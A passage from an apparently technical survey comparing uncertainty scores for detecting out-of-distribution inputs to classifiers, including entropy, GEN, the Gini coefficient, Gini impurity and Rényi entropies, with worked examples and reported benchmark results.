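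"Significantly" here describes the size of the gain, which sometimes exceeded the noise. On scenes from LSUN, the same network's FPR95 fell from 35.2% to 30.4%, with standard deviations over five runs below half a point. AUROC gains were larger on CIFAR-100, at about 1.5 to 2 points, than on the other two datasets. This fits the formula, since a classifier with 100 classes and an accuracy of about 77% probably assigns more probability to classes other than its first choice.

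### Networks trained to give high entropy

Ordinary training pushes the entropy towards 0 because it rewards a probability close to 1 for the correct class. Macêdo and colleagues designed a loss, IsoMax, that keeps the entropy high without lowering the classifier's accuracy.

A network trained with IsoMax learns a prototype, or typical point, for each class in the space of its final features. The logit for a class is minus the distance from the image's features to that prototype. The loss multiplies every logit by 10 during training, but this factor is removed when the finished network is used. Suppose there are ten classes, and an image lies at distance 1 from the correct prototype and at distance 2 from the others. With the factor, the correct logit is 10 higher than the others, so the correct class gets a probability of 99.96% and the loss is already close to zero. Without it, the difference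 is 1 and the probability is only 23%. The prediction is the same, but the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30.

With 77% of the probability outside the top class, the way it is spread among the other classes can affect the score much more. Macêdo and colleagues also found that an OOD image tends to be about equally far from all the prototypes, whereas an ID image is closest to its own, so the OOD image has even higher entropy. Both entropies are near the maximum, but detection depends only on the difference between them.

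An earlier version, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2019), also includes results for IsoMax with the MSP, so the effect of the score can be separated from the effect of the training. The following values are averages over the 18 combinations.

| Training loss | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 86.6% | 52.4% |
| Ordinary | Entropy | 87.4% | 49.8% |
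| IsoMax | MSP | 94.3% | 31.5% |
| IsoMax | Entropy | 95.5% | 26.5% |

Switching from MSP to entropy lowered the FPR95 by 2.6 points on ordinary networks and by 5.0 points on IsoMax networks, so entropy does seem to help more when the network's outputs have high entropy. But changing the loss while keeping the MSP lowered the FPR95 by 20.9 points, so most of the improvement from combining the two changes came from the training.

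Entropy was not always better, even with IsoMax. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, entropy raised the AUROC of both networks but worsened their FPR95, from 72.5% to 76.6% for the DenseNet and from 77.5% to 79.8% for the ResNet.

IsoMax requires retraining, so only the first two rows of the table apply to a classifier that is already trained. The successors to IsoMax also use scores other than plain entropy. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) introduced a minimum distance score, and *Towards Robust Deep Learning Using Entropic Losses* (Macêdo, 2022) added a third loss with a score that combines entropy and logits.

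### The generalized entropy score

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, kept ordinary networks and changed the entropy formula instead. They wanted a score for commercial classifiers that return only probabilities and whose training data may be confidential. Their generalized entropy score, GEN, adds up one term for each of the M most likely classes:

G_γ(p) = the sum of p_i^γ (1 − p_i)^γ over the M largest probabilities.

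The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. A high sum suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. If γ were 1 and the sum included all K classes, it would equal the Gini impurity.

Training pushes predictions for ID images towards one class, so Liu and colleagues treat even a small departure from certainty as a possible sign of an unfamiliar input. Shannon entropy responds only weakly to such departures. The table shows this for two classes, with each measure as a percentage of its maximum.

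| Larger probability | Shannon entropy | GEN with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 58% |

A small γ has this effect because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a small power brings it much closer to 1. For example, 0.001 to the power 0.1 is about 0.5, so when γ is 0.1, a class with probability 0.001 contributes more than half as much as a class with probability 0.5.

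With two classes, this magnification does not change the ranking, because both measures rise steadily as the larger probability falls towards one half. With more classes, it can change the ranking because it changes the weight of the unlikely ones. Suppose a classifier gives one image 0.5 for each of two classes, and another image 0.97 for one class and 0.01 for each of three others. The Shannon entropy is 0.69 for the first and 0.17 for the second, so the first looks more likely to be out-of-distribution. With γ = 0.1, GEN gives 1.74 and 2.59, which reverses the order.

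For small γ, GEN therefore behaves somewhat like a count of the classes that receive more than a negligible probability. This could help with lookalike classes, since the count is only about two when the network splits the probability for a terrier image between two breeds. It could also hurt when the network assigns small probabilities to many classes for an ID image.

### Why GEN ignores the least likely classes

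GEN's sensitivity to small probabilities is useful, but it causes a problem with a thousand classes. Suppose 900 of them have a probability of one in a million each. Together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability, but with γ = 0.1 each adds 0.25 to the score, for a total of 226. If their probabilities fell to one in ten million, the total would fall to about 180. This drop of 46 is far larger than the 1.74 that an even split between two classes contributes, although probabilities this small hardly affect the prediction. The same change would alter the Shannon entropy by only about 0.01.

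Liu and colleagues keep only the M largest probabilities. They argue that small random variations among the unlikely classes could otherwise determine the order of the scores, and that this problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet-1K they set M to 100, so the score ignores the 900 least likely classes.

GEN is related to the uniform distribution in the same way as Shannon entropy, at least before the cut. Liu and colleagues show that any smooth, concave entropy G that treats all classes alike has a matching measure of how far the probabilities p are from the uniform distribution u, equal to G(u) − G(p). For Shannon entropy, this is log K − H(p), the KL divergence from before.

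### Results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues compared the scores on six pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. The OOD images came from OpenImage-O (a broad collection of photographs), iNaturalist (plants and animals), ImageNet-O (unknown objects that are especially hard for ImageNet classifiers), and a dataset of textures. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets.

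| Classifier | MSP | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Average | 81.6% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

Shannon entropy did better than MSP on all six classifiers, by 1.5 points on average, which agrees with the small gains Macêdo and colleagues found on ordinary networks. GEN added another 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues compute both Shannon entropy and GEN over only the top M classes, so this gain should come mainly from GEN's different formula rather than from leaving out the other classes.

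*GEN* claims in its abstract an average improvement of at least 3.5 points over other post-hoc methods. The gain was that large over methods such as MSP, ODIN and the largest logit, but not over Shannon entropy, the closest competitor on average. On ViT, GEN was slightly behind two scores that use the raw logits, the better of which reached 94.9%.

The results at a fixed threshold were less consistent. The average FPR95 was 61.5% for MSP, 57.6% for Shannon entropy and 54.5% for GEN. On BiT, however, MSP had the lowest rate, at 78.7% compared with about 81% for both entropies. On ImageNet-O, GEN raised BiT's AUROC from 57% to 66%, but at the usual threshold all three scores accepted about 97% of the OOD images. Methods that also used the network's internal features and statistics from the training data usually did better than GEN. ViM, one of these methods, averaged about 90% AUROC over the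 six classifiers.

### Choosing γ and M

MSP and Shannon entropy have no settings, but GEN has two, the exponent γ and the number of top classes M. Liu and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and values of M up to all 1,000 classes. Smaller values of γ gave better results on average, and the top 100 classes were enough. They chose γ = 0.1 and M = 100 after also checking how the best values varied with the type of network. Since 0.1 was the smallest exponent they compared on BiT and Swin, a smaller one might have done better on those networks.

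Liu and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on the same four OOD datasets they used to compare the methods. This gives GEN an advantage over scores with nothing to tune, and they acknowledge that this kind of evaluation is unsuitable for real applications. As a check, they kept the settings and tested GEN on two new datasets of scenes, SUN and Places. GEN still did better than the other post-hoc methods, but only by about one point.

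A classifier with 20 classes can't use M = 100. Liu and colleagues describe their choice as about 10% of the classes, which would be only two here, and their experiments don't show whether that proportion suits small classifiers. Shannon entropy doesn't require choosing M, which is useful when there are no OOD examples to compare settings on.

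## The Gini coefficient and other measures of inequality

Entropy measures the spread of a classifier's probabilities by treating each label as more or less surprising. We can also measure the spread as income inequality, by treating the classes as people and their probabilities as incomes that add up to 1. Inequality is high when the classifier is confident, because one class has almost all the probability, and it falls to zero when every class is equally likely. Economists have several measures of inequality, the best known being the Gini coefficient. Each can serve as an OOD score, where low inequality suggests that the input is OOD.

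### The Lorenz curve

The Gini coefficient is calculated from a graph called the Lorenz curve. The curve for the cat photograph takes the classes in order from least to most probable: truck (0.6%), dog (11.8%) and cat (87.6%). The horizontal axis shows the share of the classes counted so far, and the vertical axis shows their combined probability. The curve starts at zero, reaches 0.6% after one third of the classes and 12.4% after two thirds, and ends at 100%.

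If all three classes had the same probability, the curve would be a diagonal line. The more unequal the probabilities, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the cat's curve is 0.21, so the cat's coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.21) = 0.58. The airplane's probabilities are nearly even, so its coefficient is only 0.11.

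Adding up the differences in probability between every pair of classes and dividing by the number of classes gives the same coefficient without a drawing. For the cat photograph, this gives (0.758 + 0.870 + 0.112) / 3 = 0.58 again.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give a general formula. If q₁ is the smallest of K class probabilities and q_K the largest, then

G = 1 − 2 × (the sum of q_k (K − k + ½) / K over all positions k).

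The sum is the area under the Lorenz curve. The kth class raises the curve linearly across its own step, of width 1/K, and keeps it raised across the K − k later steps. The ½ is there because the class adds half as much area on its own step as on each later one.

### The number of guesses

The formula becomes simpler if the classes are ranked from most to least probable. Let p₍₁₎ be the largest probability and p₍K₎ the smallest. The class in position k from the bottom has rank r = K − k + 1 from the top, so K − k + ½ equals r − ½. Now define

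R = 1 × p₍₁₎ + 2 × p₍₂₎ + … + K × p₍K₎.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the area under the Lorenz curve is (R − ½)/K, and therefore

G = 1 − 2(R − ½)/K = (K + 1 − 2R)/K.

R is the guessing entropy, a quantity from cryptography. If the classifier's probabilities are right, R is the average number of guesses needed to find the correct class by asking "Is it a cat?", "Is it a dog?" and so on, starting with the most probable class. R is 1.13 for the cat photograph and 1.83 for the airplane, although no guess would be correct for the airplane because the classifier has no airplane class.

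When one class has all the probability, the first guess is always correct, so R = 1 and G has its maximum value, (K − 1)/K. This is 0.67 with three classes and 0.999 with a thousand. When all classes have the same probability, R = (K + 1)/2 and G = 0.

For a given classifier, K is fixed, so G falls linearly as R rises. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC, so any AUROC measured for guessing entropy also holds for the Gini coefficient.

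Because R multiplies each probability by its rank, the least likely classes can have a large effect when there are many of them. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 classes each have a probability of one in a million. Their average rank is about 550, so together they add about 0.5 to R. Splitting the probability evenly between two classes, instead of giving it all to one, also raises R by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. If the 900 probabilities fell to one in ten million, they would add only 0.05. GEN avoids a more severe form of this problem by ignoring the least likely classes.

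### Gini impurity

Corrado Gini, an Italian statistician, also gave his name to Gini impurity:

1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²).

Gini impurity is the probability that two random draws differ. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a bag of shapes, where the first shape is put back before the second is drawn. If half of the shapes are triangles and half are circles, the draws match with a probability of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the impurity is also 0.5. If 90% are triangles and the rest are circles, the draws match with a probability of 0.82, so the impurity is 0.18. For a classifier, the draws are two labels picked at random according to its probabilities. They differ 22% of the time for the cat photograph and 65% of the time for the airplane.

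Gini impurity rises as the probabilities spread out, whereas the Gini coefficient falls. But one is not the negative of the other, as the table shows for the four examples used earlier for entropy.

| Probabilities over ten classes | Guessing entropy | Gini coefficient | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for one class, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 for each of two classes | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
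| 0.5 for one class, 0.056 for each of the others | 3.50 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 for every class | 5.50 | 0 | 0.90 |

The first two rows have almost the same Gini coefficient but very different impurities, because squaring a probability of 0.01 makes it negligible, while multiplying it by a rank of 8 or 9 does not. With a small change to the first row, the two scores would rank the two images differently. If the top class had 0.88 and the other nine shared the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.78, and this image would look more suspect than the one split evenly between two classes. Its impurity would be 0.22, which would make it look much less suspect.

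Gini impurity is also the special case of GEN with γ = 1 and all K classes, because Σp_i(1 − p_i) = 1 − Σp_i².

### Other measures from economics

The Theil index turns out to be Shannon entropy in another form. For K incomes x₁, …, x_K with mean μ, it is

T = (1/K) × the sum of (x_i/μ) log(x_i/μ).

When the incomes are class probabilities, the mean is 1/K, so x_i/μ is K × p_i. Substituting this gives

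T = the sum of p_i log(K p_i) = log K − H(p).

This is the same KL divergence from the uniform distribution as before. For the cat photograph, it is 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70.

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so for class probabilities it is Σp_i², or one minus the Gini impurity. The negative logarithm of the index, −log Σp_i², is the collision entropy, which ranks inputs in the same order as the Gini impurity. The table lists the equivalent scores.

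| Measure from economics | Value for class probabilities | Gives the same ranking as |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the largest firm | p₍₁₎ | MSP |
| Theil index | log K − H(p) | Negative Shannon entropy |
| Herfindahl index | Σp_i² | Negative Gini impurity, negative collision entropy |
| Gini coefficient | (K + 1 − 2R)/K | Negative guessing entropy |

Only the last row adds a ranking that MSP, Shannon entropy and GEN do not already provide.

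### Criteria for choosing a measure

Hurley and Rickard's paper offers a possible reason to prefer the Gini coefficient. They work in signal processing, where a list of numbers is "sparse" if a few of them account for most of the total. Of the fifteen measures of sparsity they compared, only the Gini coefficient satisfied all six of their criteria, four of which go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality.

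The comparison covers lists of any length and any total, but a classifier always returns K numbers that add up to 1, so most of the criteria are redundant.

| Criterion | Requirement | With K classes and a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without reversing their order, lowers the measure | Applies |
| Scaling | Multiplying every income by the same number changes nothing | Never arises |
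| Rising Tide | Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers the measure | Follows from Robin Hood after rescaling |
| Bill Gates | Making one person ever richer eventually raises the measure | Follows from Robin Hood after rescaling |
| Cloning | Adding an identical copy of the population changes nothing | Never arises |
| Babies | Adding people with no income raises the measure | Never arises |

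When the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, Rising Tide has the same effect as Robin Hood. Adding 0.1 to each of the cat photograph's probabilities gives a total of 1.3, and dividing by 1.3 brings the total back to 1. The new probabilities are 75% for cat, 17% for dog and 8% for truck, so probability has moved from the most probable class to the other two.

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying the Robin Hood and Scaling properties also satisfies Bill Gates, and that if it also satisfies Cloning, it satisfies Babies. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) uses these results to check a newer measure of variability.

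Robin Hood is therefore the only criterion left to test. The Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index and negative Shannon entropy all satisfy it. MSP satisfies it only partly, because moving probability from the second class to the third leaves the largest probability unchanged. This is a reason to prefer any of the other three to MSP if the spread among the less probable classes matters, but it gives no reason to choose among them.

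Hurley and Rickard say something similar about the runner-up in their comparison, the Hoyer measure, which fails only Cloning. They note that it satisfies every criterion when the number of values is fixed. For probabilities, the Hoyer measure is

(√K − 1/√(Σp_i²)) / (√K − 1),

which depends only on Σp_i² and so ranks inputs in the same order as negative Gini impurity. By their own criteria, then, the Gini coefficient and Gini impurity are equally good for a fixed set of classes.

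Shannon entropy falls as inequality rises, so it fails a test for measures that should rise. In the comparison, two versions of it satisfy none of the criteria and so seem to do much worse. One of these versions equals twice the ordinary entropy when the values are probabilities. The OOD score is the negative of entropy, which passes this test.

The Cloning and Babies properties would matter to an engineer who wanted to use one threshold for several classifiers, but even with a measure that satisfies both, the engineer still has to set each classifier's threshold from its own ID data. For example, an even split between two classes has a Gini coefficient of 0 if the classifier has only those two classes, 0.8 if it has ten and 0.998 if it has a thousand.

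### The Gini coefficient as an OOD detector

Hala Abdelkader of Deakin University and four colleagues proposed the Gini coefficient for OOD detection in 2024, in the new-ideas track of ASE, a conference on automated software engineering. They argued that many detectors have settings that engineers must tune on OOD data, but engineers often can't know what OOD data a system will receive. Like MSP, the Gini coefficient has no settings to tune, so the case for switching from MSP depends on how much better the Gini coefficient performs.

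In the abstract, Abdelkader and colleagues report that it beats MSP on common benchmark datasets. For a classifier trained on MNIST digits, they report that it improved the "OOD detection rate" by 4% on CIFAR-10 photographs and by more than 50% on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The improvement on EMNIST would be remarkable, since handwritten letters are much closer to digits than photographs are.

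It is unclear from the abstract whether these percentages are relative improvements or percentage points. If MSP detected 40% of the letters, a relative improvement of 50% would raise the rate to 60%, but an improvement of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. The detection rate also depends on the threshold, and a detector that flags more letters may also flag more digits. The abstract gives neither a false-alarm rate nor an AUROC. It also gives no results for entropy, so any score that uses the whole distribution might produce the same gain.

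There is nevertheless a reason to think that the Gini coefficient could change the ranking on such a classifier. Lecture slides from the University of Catania (2026) show an MNIST classifier giving high confidence to most CIFAR-10 photographs and to most images from K49, a set of Japanese characters. When MSP is this close to 1, entropy usually ranks inputs in nearly the same order as MSP. The Gini coefficient has more room to differ. With ten classes and an MSP of m, where m is at least 0.5, R lies between

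1 + (1 − m) and 1 + 5(1 − m).

For a given MSP, R is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to one other class and highest when the other nine share it equally. Suppose a badly written 4 has an MSP of 0.98, with the other 0.02 on 9, and a letter has an MSP of 0.99, with the other 0.01 spread evenly. R is 1.02 for the digit and 1.05 for the letter, so the letter is more suspect by the Gini coefficient, even though the digit is more suspect by both MSP and entropy.

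The Gini coefficient would therefore do better if unclear digits resembled one other digit while letters vaguely resembled many. It would do worse if the letters mostly resembled two digits each. No score in this section would detect a letter O that the network classifies as a zero with full confidence. The published gains are consistent with the favourable case, but they come from a ten-class problem with small greyscale images. With a thousand classes, the upper limit becomes 1 + 500(1 − m), so the least likely classes could dominate the score.

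In a later paper, *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people who work with machine-learning systems. Seventeen of them listed OOD data among their five main problems in production. The paper also proposes safeguards for such systems, and the OOD safeguard, as described, uses MSP with a threshold.

### Gini impurity for ordering tests

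Researchers have studied Gini impurity more thoroughly than the Gini coefficient, but mostly for finding a classifier's mistakes. Their results are not evidence for using the Gini coefficient, because the two scores can rank inputs differently.

Feng and colleagues developed DeepGini for testing classifiers when labels are expensive. They point out that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. If a team has 10,000 unlabelled test images and can label only some of them, it should start with those the classifier probably gets wrong. DeepGini calculates the Gini impurity of each prediction and ranks the images from highest to lowest impurity. For example, an image with the prediction (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has an impurity of 0.64, so it ranks above images with the predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), at 0.54, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), at 0.34.

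They measured the quality of the order with the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is the area under a curve that plots the share of mistakes found against the share of images checked. They rescaled it so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes it equal to the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

On an MNIST classifier, DeepGini scored 0.984. The alternatives were coverage methods, which are based on an idea from ordinary software testing and favour images that activate parts of the network not activated by other images. The best of them scored 0.658, and some did worse than a random order. DeepGini sorted the images in less than half a second, while one of the two best coverage methods took about 20 minutes.

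This comparison shows that class probabilities are useful for finding mistakes, but not that squaring them is the best way to use them. Feng and colleagues chose Gini impurity over entropy, which they describe as "almost equivalent", because impurity is simpler to explain and needs no logarithms. They did not test entropy or MSP, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used MSP to find mistakes.

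Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ran the missing comparison. They used three image datasets and one dataset of IMDb film reviews, and repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained models. Their difficult test inputs had more realistic damage than the adversarial images used by Feng and colleagues, such as noise and blur in images and typing errors in reviews. Adversarial images are usually altered only just enough to change the prediction, so several classes tend to keep a fairly high probability, which makes the images easy to detect with DeepGini. The table gives the average APFD.

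| Test set | Gini impurity | MSP | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.22% | 98.22% | 98.20% |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 87.80% | 88.09% | 87.27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.35% | 86.42% | 86.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 72.36% | 72.26% | 72.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.89% | 70.81% | 70.97% |
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 68.90% | 68.79% | 69.03% |
| IMDb | 73.52% | 73.52% | 73.52% |
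| IMDb with corrupted reviews | 68.93% | 68.93% | 68.93% |

Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini beats the coverage methods, but found no statistically significant difference between Gini impurity, MSP and entropy. The largest gap in the table is 0.8 points, and no score is best in every case. The three scores necessarily give identical results on IMDb, because its reviews are either positive or negative, and with two classes all three depend only on the larger probability. The Gini coefficient would have given the same result.

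They also used each score to choose new examples for retraining. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining on the examples chosen by Gini impurity gave accuracy 0.57 points higher than retraining on randomly chosen ones. The gain was 0.55 points for entropy and 0.42 for MSP, and again the differences were not significant.

The corrupted inputs that Weiss and Tonella call out-of-distribution still belong to the known classes, and the APFD counts mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs. The study therefore shows only that the three scores are interchangeable for finding errors on small classifiers with two or ten classes. The scores could still differ on new classes, or when the probability outside the top class is spread over hundreds of classes.

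### Gini impurity for deciding which predictions to trust

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, wanted to reject any prediction that was likely to be wrong, whether the input was ID or OOD. They show that the best possible detector would reject an input when its true probability of error exceeds a threshold. Nobody knows this probability, so they replaced it with estimates calculated from the classifier's output. One version of their method uses 1 − MSP. The other uses the ratio

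(1 − Σp_i²) / Σp_i².

The ratio rises whenever Gini impurity rises, so it puts inputs in the same order.

They justify the second version with limits on the true probability of error. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the probability of error lies between

1 − √(Σp_i²) and 1 − Σp_i².

For the cat photograph, these limits are 11.6% and 21.9%. But if the probabilities are exactly right, the probability of error is 1 − MSP, or 12.4%, and MSP is the best possible score for finding mistakes. Gini impurity can therefore do better only when the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

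In that case, the limits widen on both sides by

Δ = 2√(2 KL(P‖p)),

where P is the true distribution of labels for the input. They widen quickly. If the classifier gives two classes 90% and 10% when the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.15 and Δ is 1.1. The limits then allow any probability of error from 0 to 1. For an OOD input, the prediction is always wrong because none of the known classes is correct, so limits that assume the true label is one of them do not apply.

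The case for Gini impurity over MSP thus has to come from experiments. Granese and colleagues report that DOCTOR outperformed ODIN, MSP and a method based on distances between features, on image and text datasets that included both ID and OOD inputs. The largest improvement they highlight is a reduction of up to 4% in the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects. In that setting, the detector can also use the network's gradients to alter the input slightly before scoring it, so the figure does not measure the gain from replacing MSP with Gini impurity on a classifier that returns only probabilities.

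## When the scores agree and when they disagree

When a classifier has two classes, MSP, entropy, the Gini coefficient and Gini impurity all rank inputs in the same order, so the choice of score doesn't matter. With three or more classes, two of these scores can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders.

### Two classes

Let p be the larger of the two probabilities, so the other is 1 − p. Each score then depends on p alone.

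| Score | With two classes | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | p | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Gini coefficient | p − ½ | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Gini impurity | 2p(1 − p) | 0.480 | 0.180 |
| Shannon entropy | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | 0.673 | 0.325 |

As p increases from ½ to 1, MSP and the Gini coefficient strictly increase, while impurity and entropy strictly decrease. All four therefore rank the inputs in the same order of confidence and give the same AUROC and FPR95. Any threshold on one score also has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, a detector that flags images with an MSP below 0.9 flags the same images as one that flags those with an entropy above 0.325.

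This is why the scores tied on the film reviews that Weiss and Tonella used. They also tested the margin, the difference between the two largest probabilities. With two classes the margin equals 2p − 1, so it tied too. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off, scored 12 to 13 points lower. The equivalence doesn't cover Monte Carlo dropout because that method combines many predictions for each input.

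### Majorization

With more than two classes, the largest probability no longer determines the rest. We can still compare two predictions without choosing a score. For each prediction, we rank the classes from most to least probable and add up the probabilities of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) defines one prediction as majorizing another if its total is at least as large at every step. The cat photograph's prediction has totals of 0.876 and 0.994 after one and two classes, and the airplane's has 0.426 and 0.742. Both reach 1 after three, so the cat's prediction majorizes the airplane's.

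All four scores must then rank the cat as more familiar. MSP is the total at the first cut-off. The Gini coefficient depends on the totals at all the cut-offs through the guessing entropy R, which equals K minus the sum of the first K − 1 totals. If no total is lower, R can't be higher, so the Gini coefficient can't be lower.

When one prediction majorizes another, a series of the Robin Hood transfers described in the previous section, from more probable to less probable classes, turns the first into the second. Each transfer raises both entropy and Gini impurity. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) gives a general condition for a measure to respect majorization in this way: it should be concave and treat all classes alike. *Diversity in Choice as Majorization* (2024) lists Shannon entropy and Gini impurity, which it calls the Gini–Simpson index, among the familiar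 diversity measures that qualify.

With two classes, majorization only has to compare the larger probability in each prediction, so it orders every pair of predictions. With three, one prediction can have the larger top probability but the smaller sum of its top two, and majorization then leaves the pair unordered. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes this as the drawback of an otherwise intuitive way to compare uncertainty, and notes that researchers usually use an entropy to order such pairs. Different entropies can order the same pair differently.

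The four scores can therefore conflict only on unordered pairs, and they agree on some of those. For example, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) are unordered because the first has the larger top probability but the smaller sum of the top two. All four scores still rank the first as more familiar.

Two related scores, the margin and GEN restricted to the most likely classes, can conflict with the others even on ordered pairs. The margin is 0 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.25 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so it ranks the more widely spread prediction as more familiar. With γ = 0.1 and the top 100 of 1,000 classes, GEN is 63 for a prediction spread evenly over 100 classes but only 50 for one spread evenly over all 1,000, so the completely uninformative prediction looks less suspect. Summing over all 1,000 classes would order this pair correctly, and such flat predictions are probably rare in practice.

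### A disputed pair

For example, a classifier with ten classes might make two predictions, A and B. A gives one class a probability of 0.75 and splits the other 0.25 evenly among the remaining nine. B gives two classes 0.5 each and the other eight zero.

| Score | A | B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Gini impurity | 0.431 | 0.500 | A |
| Shannon entropy | 1.112 | 0.693 | B |
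| Gini coefficient | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |

A's largest probability is 0.75 and B's is 0.50. Adding the second-largest brings B's total to 1 but A's to only 0.78, and A's total stays lower until all ten classes are included. MSP uses only the first total, which is higher for A. The Gini coefficient gives all the totals equal weight, and B's is higher for eight of the nine that can differ.

Gini impurity squares the probabilities, so A's nine unlikely classes together contribute only 0.007 of the 0.569 sum of squares, and the top class contributes the rest. The same nine classes contribute 0.896 of the total entropy of 1.112, because they share a quarter of the probability and each has a surprisal (−ln p) of 3.58.

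The scores differ in how high A's top probability must be, with the remainder spread evenly, for A to rank level with B. The required probability is 0.50 for MSP, 0.70 for impurity, about 0.865 for entropy and 0.90 for the Gini coefficient. GEN with γ = 0.1 over all ten classes ranks A as more suspect than B until the other nine classes together hold less than about two parts in ten million of the probability.

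The correct order depends on what the images show. For a classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, A could be a truck partly hidden by a tree, and B could be a fox, which looks somewhat like both a cat and a dog. Only the truck is in-distribution, so MSP and impurity order the pair correctly. But A could also be a tractor, which shares some features with trucks and few with the other classes, and B could be a blurred photograph of a cat. Then only B is in-distribution, and entropy and the Gini coefficient give the correct order. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the cases.

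An engineer can check how the classifier distributes probability when it is uncertain about held-out ID images. If it mostly splits the probability between two similar classes, MSP will give many ID images a low score, and entropy or the Gini coefficient may work better. If it tends to leave a little probability on every class, entropy and the Gini coefficient will penalise ID images more than MSP does. The check is incomplete without OOD images, which could show the same pattern.

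*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared entropy with MSP across many networks, using unknown classes at 11 levels of severity. For the median network, entropy did better at every level except 7, 8 and 9. The study chose the unknown classes separately for each network and score, because reusing the classes chosen with MSP might have favoured entropy. This makes the comparison fairer, but the two scores may have been tested on different images, so the gains can't be attributed only to ranking the same images differently.

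### The Rényi family

MSP, Gini impurity and Shannon entropy give the same rankings as three members of one family, the Rényi entropies. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(p) = log(p₁^α + … + p_K^α) / (1 − α).

The formula is undefined at α = 1, where it would divide by zero, but its value approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it gives the collision entropy, −log Σp_i², which ranks inputs in the same order as Gini impurity. As α grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum, and the value approaches the min-entropy, −log MSP.

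| Order | Equivalent score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | None of the four | 1.722 | 0.693 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1.112 | 0.693 |
| 2 | Gini impurity | 0.563 | 0.693 |
| Infinite | MSP | 0.288 | 0.693 |

B has the same entropy at every order in the table because its two likely classes have equal probabilities. A's entropy falls as the order rises, because a higher power shrinks the unlikely classes relative to the top one. The two entropies cross at an order of about 1.6. Shannon entropy and Gini impurity therefore disagree because they give different weight to the unlikely classes.

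*On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex* (2026) states that Rényi entropy respects majorization at every order, but that only finite orders above zero always give different values to two predictions when one strictly majorizes the other. At infinite order, which ranks predictions as MSP does, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) tie, although the first majorizes the second. MSP can therefore tie two predictions that majorization orders, but it can't reverse their order. At order 0, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of classes with nonzero probability. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so this would be log K for every input and useless as a score.

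*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses a Rényi entropy with an order between 0 and 1 as an OOD score, summed over only the M most likely classes. Like GEN, this Rényi entropy gives small probabilities more weight than Shannon entropy does.

The Gini coefficient is not equivalent to any member of the family. A Rényi entropy of finite order adds up one term per class, and each term depends only on that class's probability. In the Gini coefficient, a class's contribution also depends on its rank, and therefore on the other probabilities. This can change how predictions are ranked. Suppose two predictions share the same values for half of the probability, but one splits the remaining half into 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other splits it into 0.25 and 0.25. The table gives the guessing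 entropy R, where a lower value means a more familiar-looking input.

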